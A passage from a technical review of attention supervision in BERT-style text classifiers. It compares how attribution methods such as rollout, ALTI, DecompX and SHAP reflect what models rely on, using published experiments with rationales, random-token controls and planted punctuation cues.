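In tests on BERT, the researchers removed the words that each method scored highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. On SST-2, the two-label version of SST, it fell by an average of 0.074 with rollout, 0.223 with integrated gradients and 0.317 with ALTI. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients between a blank input and the real one. The paper acknowledges that ALTI leaves out the classifier, so it cannot show which label a word supports. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward networks.

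Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, identify another loss of information: both rollout and ALTI reduce each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer. DecompX keeps the vectors. It splits the vector at every position into one part per input word,

x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k),

and sends each part through the value matrices, residual connections, normalisation steps, feed-forward networks and classifier. At the end, each word has a positive or negative score for each label, and these add up to the model's own score for that label.

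The two small networks for "great film !" show the difference. The first computes 3m + s. In the second, from the discussion of mixing, "great" collects the punctuation in layer 1, and [CLS] takes only the punctuation from "great" in layer 2. The table counts only the vector entries that matter for the label, with attention weights rounded to 0 or 1.

| Measure | 3m + s: "great" | 3m + s: "!" | Mixing at "great": "great" | Mixing at "great": "!" |
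|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ALTI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DecompX | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in score when "awful" or "?" replaces the token | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Rollout and ALTI both detect the punctuation, but they cannot distinguish a network where "great" has some effect from one where it has none. ALTI records that half of the vector at "great" comes from the word and that [CLS] reads this vector, but it does not record that [CLS] uses only the half that comes from elsewhere. DecompX gets the proportions right for both networks because it tracks which vector entries each word contributed.

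Modarressi and colleagues compared the methods on fine-tuned BERT models by masking the highest-scoring words instead of deleting them. On SST-2, the probability of the predicted label fell by an average of 0.340 with integrated gradients, 0.416 with ALTI and 0.627 with DecompX. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, ALTI (0.515) did worse than integrated gradients (0.579), and DecompX reached 0.703. Removing the classifier from the calculation harmed DecompX more than removing the feed-forward networks did, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from accounting for which directions in the [CLS] vector affect the label.

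DecompX still has to approximate in the feed-forward networks, where the activation function isn't linear. It divides the function's output by its input and multiplies each word's part of the input by that ratio. The resulting parts add up to the output, but the division of credit is partly a convention. If two words contribute +2 and −3 to an entry, and the function turns negative sums into zero, the ratio is zero and neither word gets any credit, although the output would rise to 2 without the word that contributed −3.

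DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it gives a word no credit for changing them. Suppose "!" makes [CLS] attend to "great" and "?" makes it attend to "film", which has a sentiment of zero. The punctuation then decides whether the score is 1 or 0, but DecompX gives all the credit to "great". Attention supervision does restrict this route at the supervised layer. If the weights stay on "great" whatever the punctuation, the punctuation cannot affect the score by changing them.

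Some of these methods take too much computation to use in the training loss. Ferreira and colleagues found attention rollout fast enough to train against, but they used ALTI and DecompX only to analyse the trained models, and even for that could not run them on long film reviews.

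## What other attribution methods show after attention supervision

One can construct a network whose attention matches a rationale but whose predictions depend on punctuation, though ordinary training may not produce such networks. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with attribution methods, which score each token's contribution to a prediction. They supervised one method during training (the guided attribution), then applied other methods to the same models (non-guided attributions). If training makes a model rely more on the words in the rationale, the non-guided scores should move towards the rationale too. If only the guided scores move, training has probably lowered the attention loss without changing which words the model relies on.

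### Where the attention loss acts

Let a_j be the weight that [CLS] gives to position j in the top layer, r_j the target from the rationale, and n the number of tokens. With absolute error, the attention loss is

L_expl = (1/n) Σ_j |a_j − r_j|.

Supervising the top layer's attention also trains the layers below it, because the gradient reaches them as well as the top layer's query and key matrices.

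However, changing only the queries and keys is probably the easiest way to lower this loss. In BERT, the last-layer vectors still identify most of their tokens, so a head can learn to pick out words like "great" without any change to those vectors. This affects the classification loss only through the attention output at [CLS], which the layer adds to the existing [CLS] vector. If the new output harms the prediction, the value matrices and the classifier can adapt, because L_expl does not constrain them. Removing the influence of unmarked words from the lower layers would require much larger changes. It would not reduce L_expl any further once the top-layer attention weights match, and it could increase L_cls.

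This is an argument about cost, not a proof, because gradient descent adjusts all layers at once. It does suggest that the result should depend on which attribution the loss supervises. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, has a different gradient. If R_l is the matrix of rollout scores after layer l, and Â_l is that layer's attention matrix averaged with the identity matrix, then R_l = Â_l R_(l−1), and a small change in the parameters gives

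dR_l = (dÂ_l) R_(l−1) + Â_l (dR_(l−1)).

The last term contains the same expression for the layer below, and so on down to layer 1. Ferreira and colleagues point out that supervision of top-layer attention has no such recursive term. With rollout, the loss can penalise a lower layer for attending to "!" even when the top layer gives all its weight to "great". The top layer's attention also controls only half of the final rollout score, and the other half comes from the previous score of [CLS].

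### Guided and non-guided scores

Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pre-trained encoder that accepts long texts, on 6,920 film review snippets from SST-2. They trained 15 models for each training method, each with a different random seed. For joint training, which minimises L_cls + λL_expl, they tried λ values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and selected 1.0.

Their attention loss is easier to satisfy than the formula suggests because, following earlier work, they multiply the attention weights by 100 and apply another softmax before comparing them with the target. Suppose 10 of 25 tokens are marked and have a weight of 0.06 each, while the other 15 share the remaining 0.4 equally. The marked tokens have 60 per cent of the attention before this sharpening and about 95 per cent after it. A model can therefore have a low attention loss and still give unmarked tokens a considerable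 share of its attention.

The main measure is plausibility AUC, the probability, as a percentage, that an attribution ranks a randomly chosen marked token above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give 50 on average. If the scores for "great", "film" and "!" are 1, 0 and 3 and only "great" is marked, the AUC is 50, because "great" ranks above "film" but below "!".

Top-layer attention is a local attribution, computed from a single layer. The other methods, including rollout, ALTI, DecompX and input×gradient, are global, meaning they take the whole network into account to varying degrees. Input×gradient multiplies a token's input vector by the gradient of the label's score. The table gives the average AUC on the SST development set.

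| Supervised attribution and training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input×gradient | ALTI | DecompX without classifier | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Attention, constrained | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, joint | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
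| Rollout, constrained | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Input×gradient, joint | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Input×gradient, constrained | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Without supervision, top-layer attention ranked marked words below unmarked ones more often than not. Joint attention supervision raised its AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. Among the other attribution methods, only ALTI changed noticeably, while rollout, input×gradient and both versions of DecompX hardly changed. Average precision and the share of marked words near the top of the ranking followed the same pattern. For example, average precision for DecompX with the classifier went from 59.8 to 59.5.

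Ferreira and colleagues also compared token scores between supervised and unsupervised models. Models trained with different seeds differ even without supervision, so the reference was the correlation between pairs of unsupervised models. Attention supervision clearly changed the correlation for attention scores but changed it very little for the other methods. It affected AUC only in the top layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the models satisfied the attention loss locally and kept using evidence from unmarked words in lower layers.

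The pattern also appeared on 50 Yelp reviews of businesses, a kind of text the models had not seen in training. Llama 3 8B drafted the rationales, and the researchers corrected them. Joint supervision raised the AUC of attention from 51.9 to 69.7, while the AUC of DecompX with the classifier went from 59.5 to 59.1.

### Forcing the loss close to its minimum

Joint training with rollout or input×gradient barely improved even the guided scores. Rollout's AUC, for instance, rose from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues trained some models on L_expl alone to find out how low each loss could go. Rollout's loss reached 0.032 when trained alone, compared with 0.064 in joint training. The gap was much smaller for attention, 0.030 compared with 0.040.

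They then varied λ from 0 to 100. Both losses came close to their minimum when λ was large enough, but rollout needed larger values. The classification loss rose as L_expl fell, though less with attention than with rollout. This supports the argument that matching the rationale is easier in the top layer than across the network.

The joint results for rollout therefore say little about what rollout supervision can do, because training had mostly ignored its loss. Ferreira and colleagues dealt with this through constrained optimisation,

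minimise L_cls subject to L_expl ≤ b,

where b is close to the lowest loss they had obtained from L_expl alone. They used Lagrangian relaxation, which adds μ(L_expl − b) to the classification loss and adjusts μ during training, so that exceeding the bound becomes more costly for as long as the model exceeds it. Among the saved versions of each model, they considered only those with a development loss less than 10 per cent above the bound, and chose the one with the lowest classification loss. None of the jointly trained models met the bound.

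Under this constraint, attention reached an AUC of 87.6, but DecompX without the classifier scored 56.8, slightly below its baseline of 57.5. So weak supervision is not a good explanation for the joint result. Constrained rollout supervision raised DecompX to 81.3 and improved every other attribution. The layer-by-layer scores also rose throughout the network.

The rollout models show that DecompX can respond to supervision in this architecture, which makes its lack of response to attention supervision more informative. Their F1 score, averaged over the two labels, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the SST test set, while the models with constrained attention supervision scored 94.5.

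Constrained input×gradient supervision was less reliable. Only about one run in three minimised both losses, so Ferreira and colleagues trained extra models until they had 15 to report. The averages for this method cover only the successful runs.

### Accuracy on other kinds of review

Researchers often use attention supervision to improve accuracy on new kinds of text, and have attributed such gains to models relying more on the words in the rationale. The evidence for the gains is mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work that found improvements across domains in natural language inference, and other work that found rationales did not necessarily help on an out-of-domain classification task.

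Ferreira and colleagues tested their SST models on four other sets of reviews. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Supervised attribution and training | SST test | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, constrained | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, joint | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
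| Rollout, constrained | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Input×gradient, joint | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Input×gradient, constrained | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

Joint attention supervision improved average performance on all four sets, most clearly on Movies, a collection of long film reviews. Much of the improvement came from having fewer bad runs, and the standard deviation across seeds on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Since DecompX attributions had hardly changed in these models, Ferreira and colleagues doubt that greater reliance on rationale words explains the gain. Joint rollout supervision produced similar gains on Movies and IMDb even though it left all six attributions nearly unchanged. In both cases, the extra loss could have steered training away from poor solutions, regardless of which words the final model uses.

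The models that seemed to rely more on marked words did worse on every set. Ferreira and colleagues also found that, across individual models, F1 on SST did not predict F1 on the other reviews. Plausibility AUC did not predict it either, whether measured on SST or on the new texts.

These results separate the gains from reliance on rationale words, but they don't show that such reliance makes a model generalise badly. Constrained rollout supervision lowered performance by 3.3 points on SST and by at most 2.5 points on any other set, so the models had become worse classifiers in general. With input×gradient, the drops were larger outside SST, up to 15 points on Movies, but the Movies results also varied widely between seeds (a standard deviation of 15 points). Both methods reduced the explanation loss almost to its minimum. A moderate increase in reliance might have a different effect, but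 none of the joint runs produced such an increase.

### Why ALTI moved

The increase in ALTI doesn't fit the simple account that only attention changed. The rise from 59.0 to 64.5, which Ferreira and colleagues call small, is too large to come from random seeds. With standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.4 over 15 runs each, the difference is about six times its standard error. ALTI rose further under the constraint, to 68.3, and reached 78.2 in models trained on the attention loss alone.

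The way ALTI combines layers offers an explanation. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* defines the final scores as the product of one contribution matrix per layer, and each matrix depends on that layer's attention weights. For [CLS] at the top layer L, the score of word k is

R_L([CLS], k) = Σ_j C_L([CLS], j) R_(L−1)(j, k),

where C_L([CLS], j) is the contribution of position j to [CLS] in the top layer and R_(L−1)(j, k) is the contribution of word k to the vector at position j before that layer. Moving attention onto "great" increases C_L([CLS], "great"). If ALTI attributes a large part of the vector at "great" to the word itself, the score of "great" rises even if no lower layer has changed.

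Rollout is a product of the same form, but it is much less sensitive to the top layer. It halves a position's own share in each layer, so after eleven layers the residual connections alone keep only about 0.05 per cent of a word's score at its own position, whereas the mixing ratios measured in BERT-base imply roughly 10 per cent. The scores of different positions may therefore be so similar before the top layer that it hardly matters where [CLS] attends. Even in the models trained on the attention loss alone, where the AUC of attention was 89.0, that of rollout was only 29.6. The lack of change in rollout is therefore weak evidence that reliance stayed the same.

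DecompX is more informative. It also includes the top-layer attention weights, so it could have detected a real increase in what [CLS] takes from the marked words. ALTI leaves out the classifier, but this can't fully explain the disagreement, because the scores from the version of DecompX without the classifier didn't change either. The small networks for "great film !" suggest another reason, which is that ALTI attributes part of the result to "great" even if [CLS] uses only the information about the punctuation in the vector at "great". ALTI scores can therefore rise in the situation that the argument from mixing describes.

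Tests on ordinary fine-tuned models also give some reason to prefer DecompX. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of tokens in SST-2 texts that DecompX scored highest, BERT's accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. It fell by 7.3 points with the next best method based on the model's internal vectors, and by 15.6 points with the best gradient-based method.

But DecompX doesn't count a word's influence on the attention weights, which supervision does restrict in the top layer. If the punctuation no longer affects where [CLS] attends, it has lost some influence that the DecompX score for "!" may not reflect. ALTI's rise could therefore reflect a limited change in reliance that DecompX partly misses. Together, the two methods support a small effect of attention supervision more than no effect.

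### What stable attributions can miss

An experiment with images shows that a model's reliance on a feature can change while attributions from methods not used to guide it stay almost the same. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without guidance, test accuracy was 78.9 per cent. They then compared several ways of guiding the classifier through its explanations and measured how much of the square's area each attribution method highlighted.

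One way was to penalise input gradients on the square. Test accuracy rose to 98.8 per cent, the same as for a classifier trained without squares, and input gradients no longer highlighted the square at all. Yet LIME, which the training had not supervised, still highlighted 32.1 per cent of its area, down from 59.8. Another method, HINT, rewards the classifier when its explanation highlights the digit. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent, but the scores from four attribution methods changed little, and one of them became worse:

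| Attribution method | Square highlighted without guidance (%) | Square highlighted with HINT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 23.1 | 21.9 |
| GradCAM | 38.7 | 46.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 40.3 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 53.8 |

Friedrich and colleagues read the remaining highlights as a sign that guided classifiers still rely on the wrong features. The accuracy figures count against that reading, since a classifier that relied heavily on a random square would make many errors. Stable attributions therefore don't guarantee that a classifier's reliance on those features is unchanged. The experiment used a small convolutional network and didn't test DecompX, so it doesn't show that the same thing happened in the SST models.

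The measure in that study rescales each explanation before counting highlighted pixels, so it records where the attribution falls and not how strongly the square affects the output. Plausibility AUC is similarly limited because it depends only on the ranking. If "great" is the only marked word and the scores for "great", "film" and "!" are 1, 0 and 3, the AUC is 50. Raising the score of "great" to 2.9 would leave the AUC at 50, but raising it to 3.1 would bring the AUC to 100. Such extremes are less likely in an average over many texts, since a general increase in the scores of marked words would move some of them above unmarked ones. Still, an unchanged AUC doesn't mean that the contributions are unchanged, and an AUC of 81.3 doesn't mean that unmarked words have no effect. Ferreira and colleagues also took the absolute values of signed scores, so a word that counts against the predicted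 label ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly in its favour.

The comparison also depends on how accurately each attribution method describes these particular models. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by keeping or removing the highest-scoring tokens, and ALTI and the two versions of DecompX did best. But they tested only models trained without attention supervision, and a method that is accurate on those models may be less accurate after supervision has changed the attention weights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) objects to this kind of test because removing tokens creates unusual inputs, a model may compensate through other pathways, and there is no ground truth to compare the result with. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) addresses the last problem with a subject–verb agreement dataset whose annotations serve as ground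 truth for attributions, but that task differs from sentiment classification.

### Evidence from other classifiers

Ferreira and colleagues think tasks other than sentiment analysis are unlikely to give a different result, but they didn't test any, and they used only one pre-trained model. An earlier comparison comes from *HateXplain* (2020), which introduced a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts with rationales for the offensive and hateful ones. The paper supervised the [CLS] attention in BERT's last layer and the single attention layer of a recurrent network, and also scored the words with LIME. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for agreement with the rationales.

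| Model | Attention, before | Attention, after | LIME, before | LIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.747 | 0.722 |
| Recurrent network | 0.643 | 0.841 | 0.650 | 0.685 |

In BERT, even the supervised attention agreed less with the rationales after supervision, so this result can't show whether other attributions follow a successful change in attention. In the recurrent network, agreement with the rationales improved by 0.198 for attention but only 0.035 for LIME. A larger rise for LIME would have been plausible, since this kind of network has no residual connection that bypasses the attention layer. But the comparison doesn't include variation between training runs, so the small rise may be due to chance.

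More recent work on hate speech makes stronger claims with less evidence. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, supervised attention, two gradient-based methods or LIME in RoBERTa and a related multilingual model. With attention supervision, F1 on the HateXplain posts rose from 0.82 to 0.84. They conclude that attention and gradient supervision improve both plausibility and faithfulness, but their results can't show this because they report neither measure for the classifiers without supervision.

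Qureshi and colleagues also compared how the attribution methods rank words. Attention and input×gradient agreed most closely, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.45, while LIME's correlations with the other methods were close to zero or negative. Because the methods agree so little, the apparent effect of supervision can depend heavily on which one a researcher uses to check it.

### Which routes fit the results

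The layer-by-layer result fits both the residual route and the mixing route, because in both the model gathers evidence from unmarked words before the top layer. The lower layers do not need to change, since they already mix information after ordinary training.

Evidence could also pass through the supervised layer itself, because the sharpened loss lets unmarked words keep some of the attention, and large value vectors could make up for small weights. An unchanged DecompX score is compatible with all of these possibilities. Exact non-identifiability is a less likely explanation, because even the longest SST text, at about 65 tokens, is too short for the proof to guarantee that alternative attention weights exist.

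The formula behind DecompX could help to tell these routes apart. Just before the top layer's first normalisation, and leaving out constant terms, the part of the [CLS] vector that comes from word k is

x_([CLS]←k) + Σ_h Σ_j α_j^h x_(j←k) W^h,

where x_(j←k) is the part of the vector at position j that comes from word k, and W^h combines the value and output matrices of head h. For an unmarked word such as "!", the term before the sums is what arrives through the residual connection. The terms for marked positions j are what arrives through mixing, and those for unmarked positions are what [CLS] still takes from them directly. Ferreira and colleagues report DecompX scores only for the total, so their results can't separate the three.

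## What changed inputs show after attention supervision

Attribution scores only estimate what a classifier relies on. Changing the text and seeing whether the prediction changes tests this more directly. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran this kind of test on models trained with attention supervision. They also repeated the training with randomly chosen tokens in place of human rationales, to see whether any gains depended on the words people had marked.

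### Human rationales and random tokens

The experiments used BERT-base and DeBERTa, a later encoder that represents a token's content and position separately. The tasks were sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and stance detection, which asks whether a text is for or against a topic. The loss covered the last layer's [CLS] attention, averaged over heads. The researchers also tried attention rollout and the average of the top three heads in BERT, and report that neither changed the results significantly.

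For each training text, the control uses as many random tokens as there are marked tokens, avoiding marked ones where possible. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three runs for BERT, trained on 500 IMDb reviews and tested on other IMDb reviews. Attention mass penalises weight on tokens outside the target, while order loss penalises ranking those tokens above the ones in the target.

| Attention loss | Human rationales | Random tokens |
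|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 |

BERT reached 0.74 without supervision. Averaged over the five losses, it reached 0.89 with human rationales and 0.87 with random tokens, so most of the gain did not depend on which words the annotators had marked. The results were similar when the same models were tested on Yelp reviews, where F1 was 0.53 without supervision and averaged 0.76 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens.

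These gains largely disappeared with more data. On the full training set of 1,472 reviews, BERT scored 0.92 without supervision, and it averaged 0.93 with human rationales and 0.91 with random tokens. DeBERTa became worse on new kinds of text. On the first part of DynaSent, a collection of sentences that are difficult for classifiers, its F1 fell from 0.70 to between 0.35 and 0.62 with human rationales, depending on the loss.

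Weak baselines account for some of the gains on small training sets. The 0.74 for unsupervised BERT has a standard deviation of 0.16 over three runs, so at least one run went badly. With 200 SST snippets, squared-error supervision gave 0.87 for human rationales and 0.86 for random tokens, compared with 0.37 without supervision. A classifier that always predicts the same label would get about 0.34, so the unsupervised models had learned almost nothing. With 100 snippets, the search for training settings selected a learning rate of 0.0000001 for the unsupervised model, which is too low to change it much in five passes through the data. A search with more than 20 trials might have produced stronger baselines.

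*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) had already reported a similar result from a similar control, using questions about images. It examined two methods that train a model to use the image regions people consider relevant. Training on irrelevant regions instead gave results within 0.3 per cent of those from training on relevant ones.

### Shuffled labels

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that attention supervision adds noise to training and so makes it harder for a model to memorise its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels. Because the words then no longer predict the label, a model can lower its training loss much further only by memorising individual texts.

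Without supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The supervised models did not converge, and their loss curves looked much the same whether supervision used human rationales or random tokens. This fits the noise explanation and could account for gains on small training sets, where overfitting is a serious problem.

The test shows that attention supervision hinders memorisation, but it does not show that noise is the reason. The attention loss can also conflict with the classification loss because both update the same parameters, and this could slow memorisation even if the attention targets were perfectly regular. The test also could not have revealed an advantage of human rationales, because shuffling the labels removes the connection between the marked words and the label.

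### SHAP scores and attention weights

The researchers scored tokens with SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributes to a prediction by hiding different combinations of tokens. If f(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in S are visible, and n is the number of tokens, the contribution of token i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)),

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The fraction weights the sets so that the result is the token's average effect over all orders in which the tokens could appear. There are far too many sets to try them all, so the researchers used an approximation on 100 test texts per dataset (21 for the stance data).

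The comparison is clearest on SST, because supervision greatly changed BERT's attention there. On the full training set, plausibility AUC for attention rose from 49 without supervision to 83 with human rationales and the KL divergence. For SHAP, it fell from 64 to 61, and it was also 61 with random tokens. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues, who found that DecompX scores did not change after they supervised a different encoder on the same kind of snippet.

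Herrewijnen and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the two AUCs don't correlate. For BERT with human rationales, the rank correlation was 0.1 on SST and 0.0 on the stance data, but 0.7 on both IMDb and HateXplain. On IMDb, both AUCs also rose with the size of the training set (correlations of 0.7 and 0.8), so the two AUCs may have risen together because better-trained models use more of the evidence that people mark.

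DeBERTa's SHAP scores did change on HateXplain. AUC was 57 without supervision, between 68 and 75 with human rationales and between 65 and 74 with random tokens. Supervision evidently affected how these models used the text, but the choice of tokens made a difference of only 1 to 3 points for any loss. (BERT's results for HateXplain can't confirm this, because the paper prints the SST figures again in their place.)

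### Reviews with a planted cue

Many words in an ordinary review could support the right label, so accuracy is weak evidence of which ones a model uses. The planted punctuation, "!" in positive reviews and "?" in negative ones, makes this much easier to tell. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested the trained models on reviews with the same planted punctuation, with their original punctuation, and with the two planted marks swapped.

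A model that uses only the punctuation should be right whenever that cue is intact, perform at about chance when it is absent, and be wrong whenever it is reversed. A model that uses only the words should do equally well on all three sets. The table gives F1 for BERT with squared error, averaged over three seeds. With the cue intact, F1 was 1.00 in every case.

| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No supervision | Human rationales | Random tokens |
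|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | cue absent | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 25% | cue reversed | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 50% | cue absent | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 50% | cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 75% | cue absent | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 75% | cue reversed | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When three quarters of the training reviews contained the punctuation cue, BERT without attention supervision did only slightly better than chance on ordinary reviews. Supervising attention with human rationales raised F1 to 0.83, while supervising it with random tokens had almost no effect. The model supervised with rationales must have learned to use something other than the cue, most likely the sentiment words that annotators had marked. This is strong evidence against the view that attention supervision doesn't change what a model relies on.

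But when the cue was reversed, the same model classified nearly every review wrongly. It had learned to recognise sentiment, but the punctuation overrode it. The small network that computes 3m + s, with m for the punctuation and s for the sentiment word, behaves the same way: the word determines the output only when the cue is absent and m is 0. BERT without attention supervision resembles a network that computes only 3m, and supervision is like adding s without reducing the weight of m.

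Nothing in the training data would have discouraged this, because the cue agreed with the label wherever it appeared. The attention loss would not have discouraged it either, because it does not penalise information that reaches [CLS] by another route.

The size of the gain also suggests that BERT learned something from the rationales that it could not easily learn from the labels. At 75 per cent, only 125 of the 500 training reviews lacked the cue. Unsupervised BERT scored 0.57 after training on 100 ordinary reviews and 0.48 after training on 200, so 125 reviews were probably too few for it to learn sentiment from the labels alone. Squared-error supervision with human rationales raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.58, both still well below 0.83. The supervised model therefore probably also learned from the marked words in the 375 reviews where the punctuation already indicated the label.

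When only a quarter of the reviews were altered, supervision also affected predictions when the two kinds of evidence conflicted. F1 with the cue reversed rose from 0.07 to 0.27, which still means that the model followed the punctuation in most reviews.

### How far the cue result generalises

Most of the other losses show the same pattern as squared error. At 75 per cent, BERT's F1 without the cue was 0.82 with human rationales as targets and 0.62 with random tokens when the loss was KL divergence, 0.78 and 0.43 with absolute error, and 0.64 and 0.59 with attention mass. Order loss is the exception, at 0.76 and 0.77, so supervision can sometimes reduce dependence on a cue even when the targets are random tokens.

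Random targets never included "!" or "?", which may help explain this. Like human rationales, they directed attention away from the punctuation, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of directing attention towards the marked words. The comparison does not show how much benefit comes from directing attention away from the punctuation.

DeBERTa, by contrast, already reached an F1 of 0.91 with 100 ordinary reviews and no attention supervision, so it had little to learn about sentiment from the rationales. Its results with absolute error were as follows.

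| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No supervision | Human rationales | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | cue absent | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 25% | cue reversed | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 50% | cue absent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 50% | cue reversed | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 75% | cue absent | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 75% | cue reversed | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

At 75 per cent, unsupervised DeBERTa classified ordinary reviews well but still followed the punctuation when it contradicted the words. Supervision with human rationales raised F1 on these reversed reviews from 0.05 to 0.37. If this difference is real, supervision made the model rely more on the words relative to the punctuation, rather than only teaching it about sentiment. But supervision with random tokens also had some effect, and the model still misclassified most of the reversed reviews.

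The DeBERTa result is less secure than the BERT one. With the KL divergence and attention mass, F1 on the reversed reviews stayed below 0.10 at 75 per cent for both kinds of target. Order loss reached 0.45 with human rationales, but F1 fell to 0.85 with the cue intact and to 0.69 without it, so the model got worse at the task in general. Supervision with absolute error also hardly changed where DeBERTa's attention fell, with an AUC of 58 before and 61 after. That makes it doubtful that closer agreement with the rationales caused the improvement.

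Several rows in the paper also appear to contain errors. For DeBERTa with squared error, every average is the same for human rationales and random tokens. Both have attention AUCs of 62, 60 and 57 at the three cue rates, whereas random tokens gave values between 48 and 50 with every other loss. The row for random tokens is therefore probably a copy of the one for human rationales, and the squared-error results can't support any comparison for DeBERTa. The row for supervision that spreads attention evenly also repeats the unsupervised row.

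The printed standard deviations don't resolve the uncertainty. For DeBERTa with human rationales and absolute error, the deviation on reversed reviews is 0.24 at all three cue rates. The other losses show the same repetition, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. If 0.24 is right for the 75 per cent condition, three runs are too few to establish the difference between 0.37 and 0.20. The difference between 0.83 and 0.57 for BERT is more convincing, mainly because three other losses also give a difference in that direction.

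Another comparison varied λ while keeping the cue in half of the training reviews. Increasing λ clearly improved performance on the reversed reviews when the targets were human rationales, but not when they were random tokens. If the rationales themselves were responsible for the improvement, we would expect stronger supervision to have a larger effect.

Replacing all the sentence-ending punctuation in a review is artificial, but similar cues occur naturally. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) cites evidence that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". But such a rating is a legitimate reason for the label, so using it is a mistake only if the classifier is supposed to judge the rest of the text.

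### Why SHAP may have missed the change

SHAP scores barely reflected the change in BERT. At 75 per cent, squared-error supervision with human rationales raised F1 without the cue by 0.28, but SHAP's AUC rose only from 54 to 55. For DeBERTa with absolute-error supervision, SHAP's AUC rose from 56 to 57.

SHAP can in principle detect such a change. Suppose that hiding a token sets its contribution to zero. In "great film !", SHAP then gives "great" 0 in the network that computes 3m and 1 in the network that computes 3m + s. The exclamation mark gets 3 in both. With only "great" marked, AUC rises from 25 to 50, counting the tie between "great" and "film" in the first network as half.

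Agreement with the rationale is a much less sensitive measure in a long review. An average IMDb rationale has 33 tokens, including many function words that may never matter to the prediction. If five of the 33 move from the middle of the ranking to the top, AUC rises by only about 8 points (5/33 × 50). If 20 punctuation marks among the 456 unmarked tokens fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUC rises by only about 4 points.

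The results for unsupervised BERT suggest that SHAP's AUC changes little even when F1 changes a lot. When the share of training reviews containing the cue rose from 25 to 75 per cent, F1 without the cue fell from 0.89 to 0.55, while SHAP's AUC fell only from 59 to 54. At that rate, the improvement in F1 from 0.55 to 0.83 should have raised AUC by about 4 points. AUC rose by 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, so it did not reveal the improvement, but it could barely have done so.

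The choice of test reviews also matters. If the explained reviews contained the cue, an unchanged score could be largely correct, because the punctuation still decided those predictions after supervision. Measuring the SHAP scores of "!" and "?" separately on reviews with and without the cue would have answered the question more directly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* similarly recommends starting from a specific shortcut that a model may have learned and finding out which attribution method reveals it best.

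SHAP and DecompX work differently, so SHAP's failure here doesn't mean that DecompX missed a similar change in the SST models of Ferreira and colleagues. But those models were never tested on reviews in which the marked words and another cue pointed to different labels, so what they rely on could have changed in ways that only such reviews would reveal.

### Deleting the attended words

Testing a model with a planted cue requires new training data, but deleting words from the input works with any trained model. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted label's probability falls after removing the words with the most attention.

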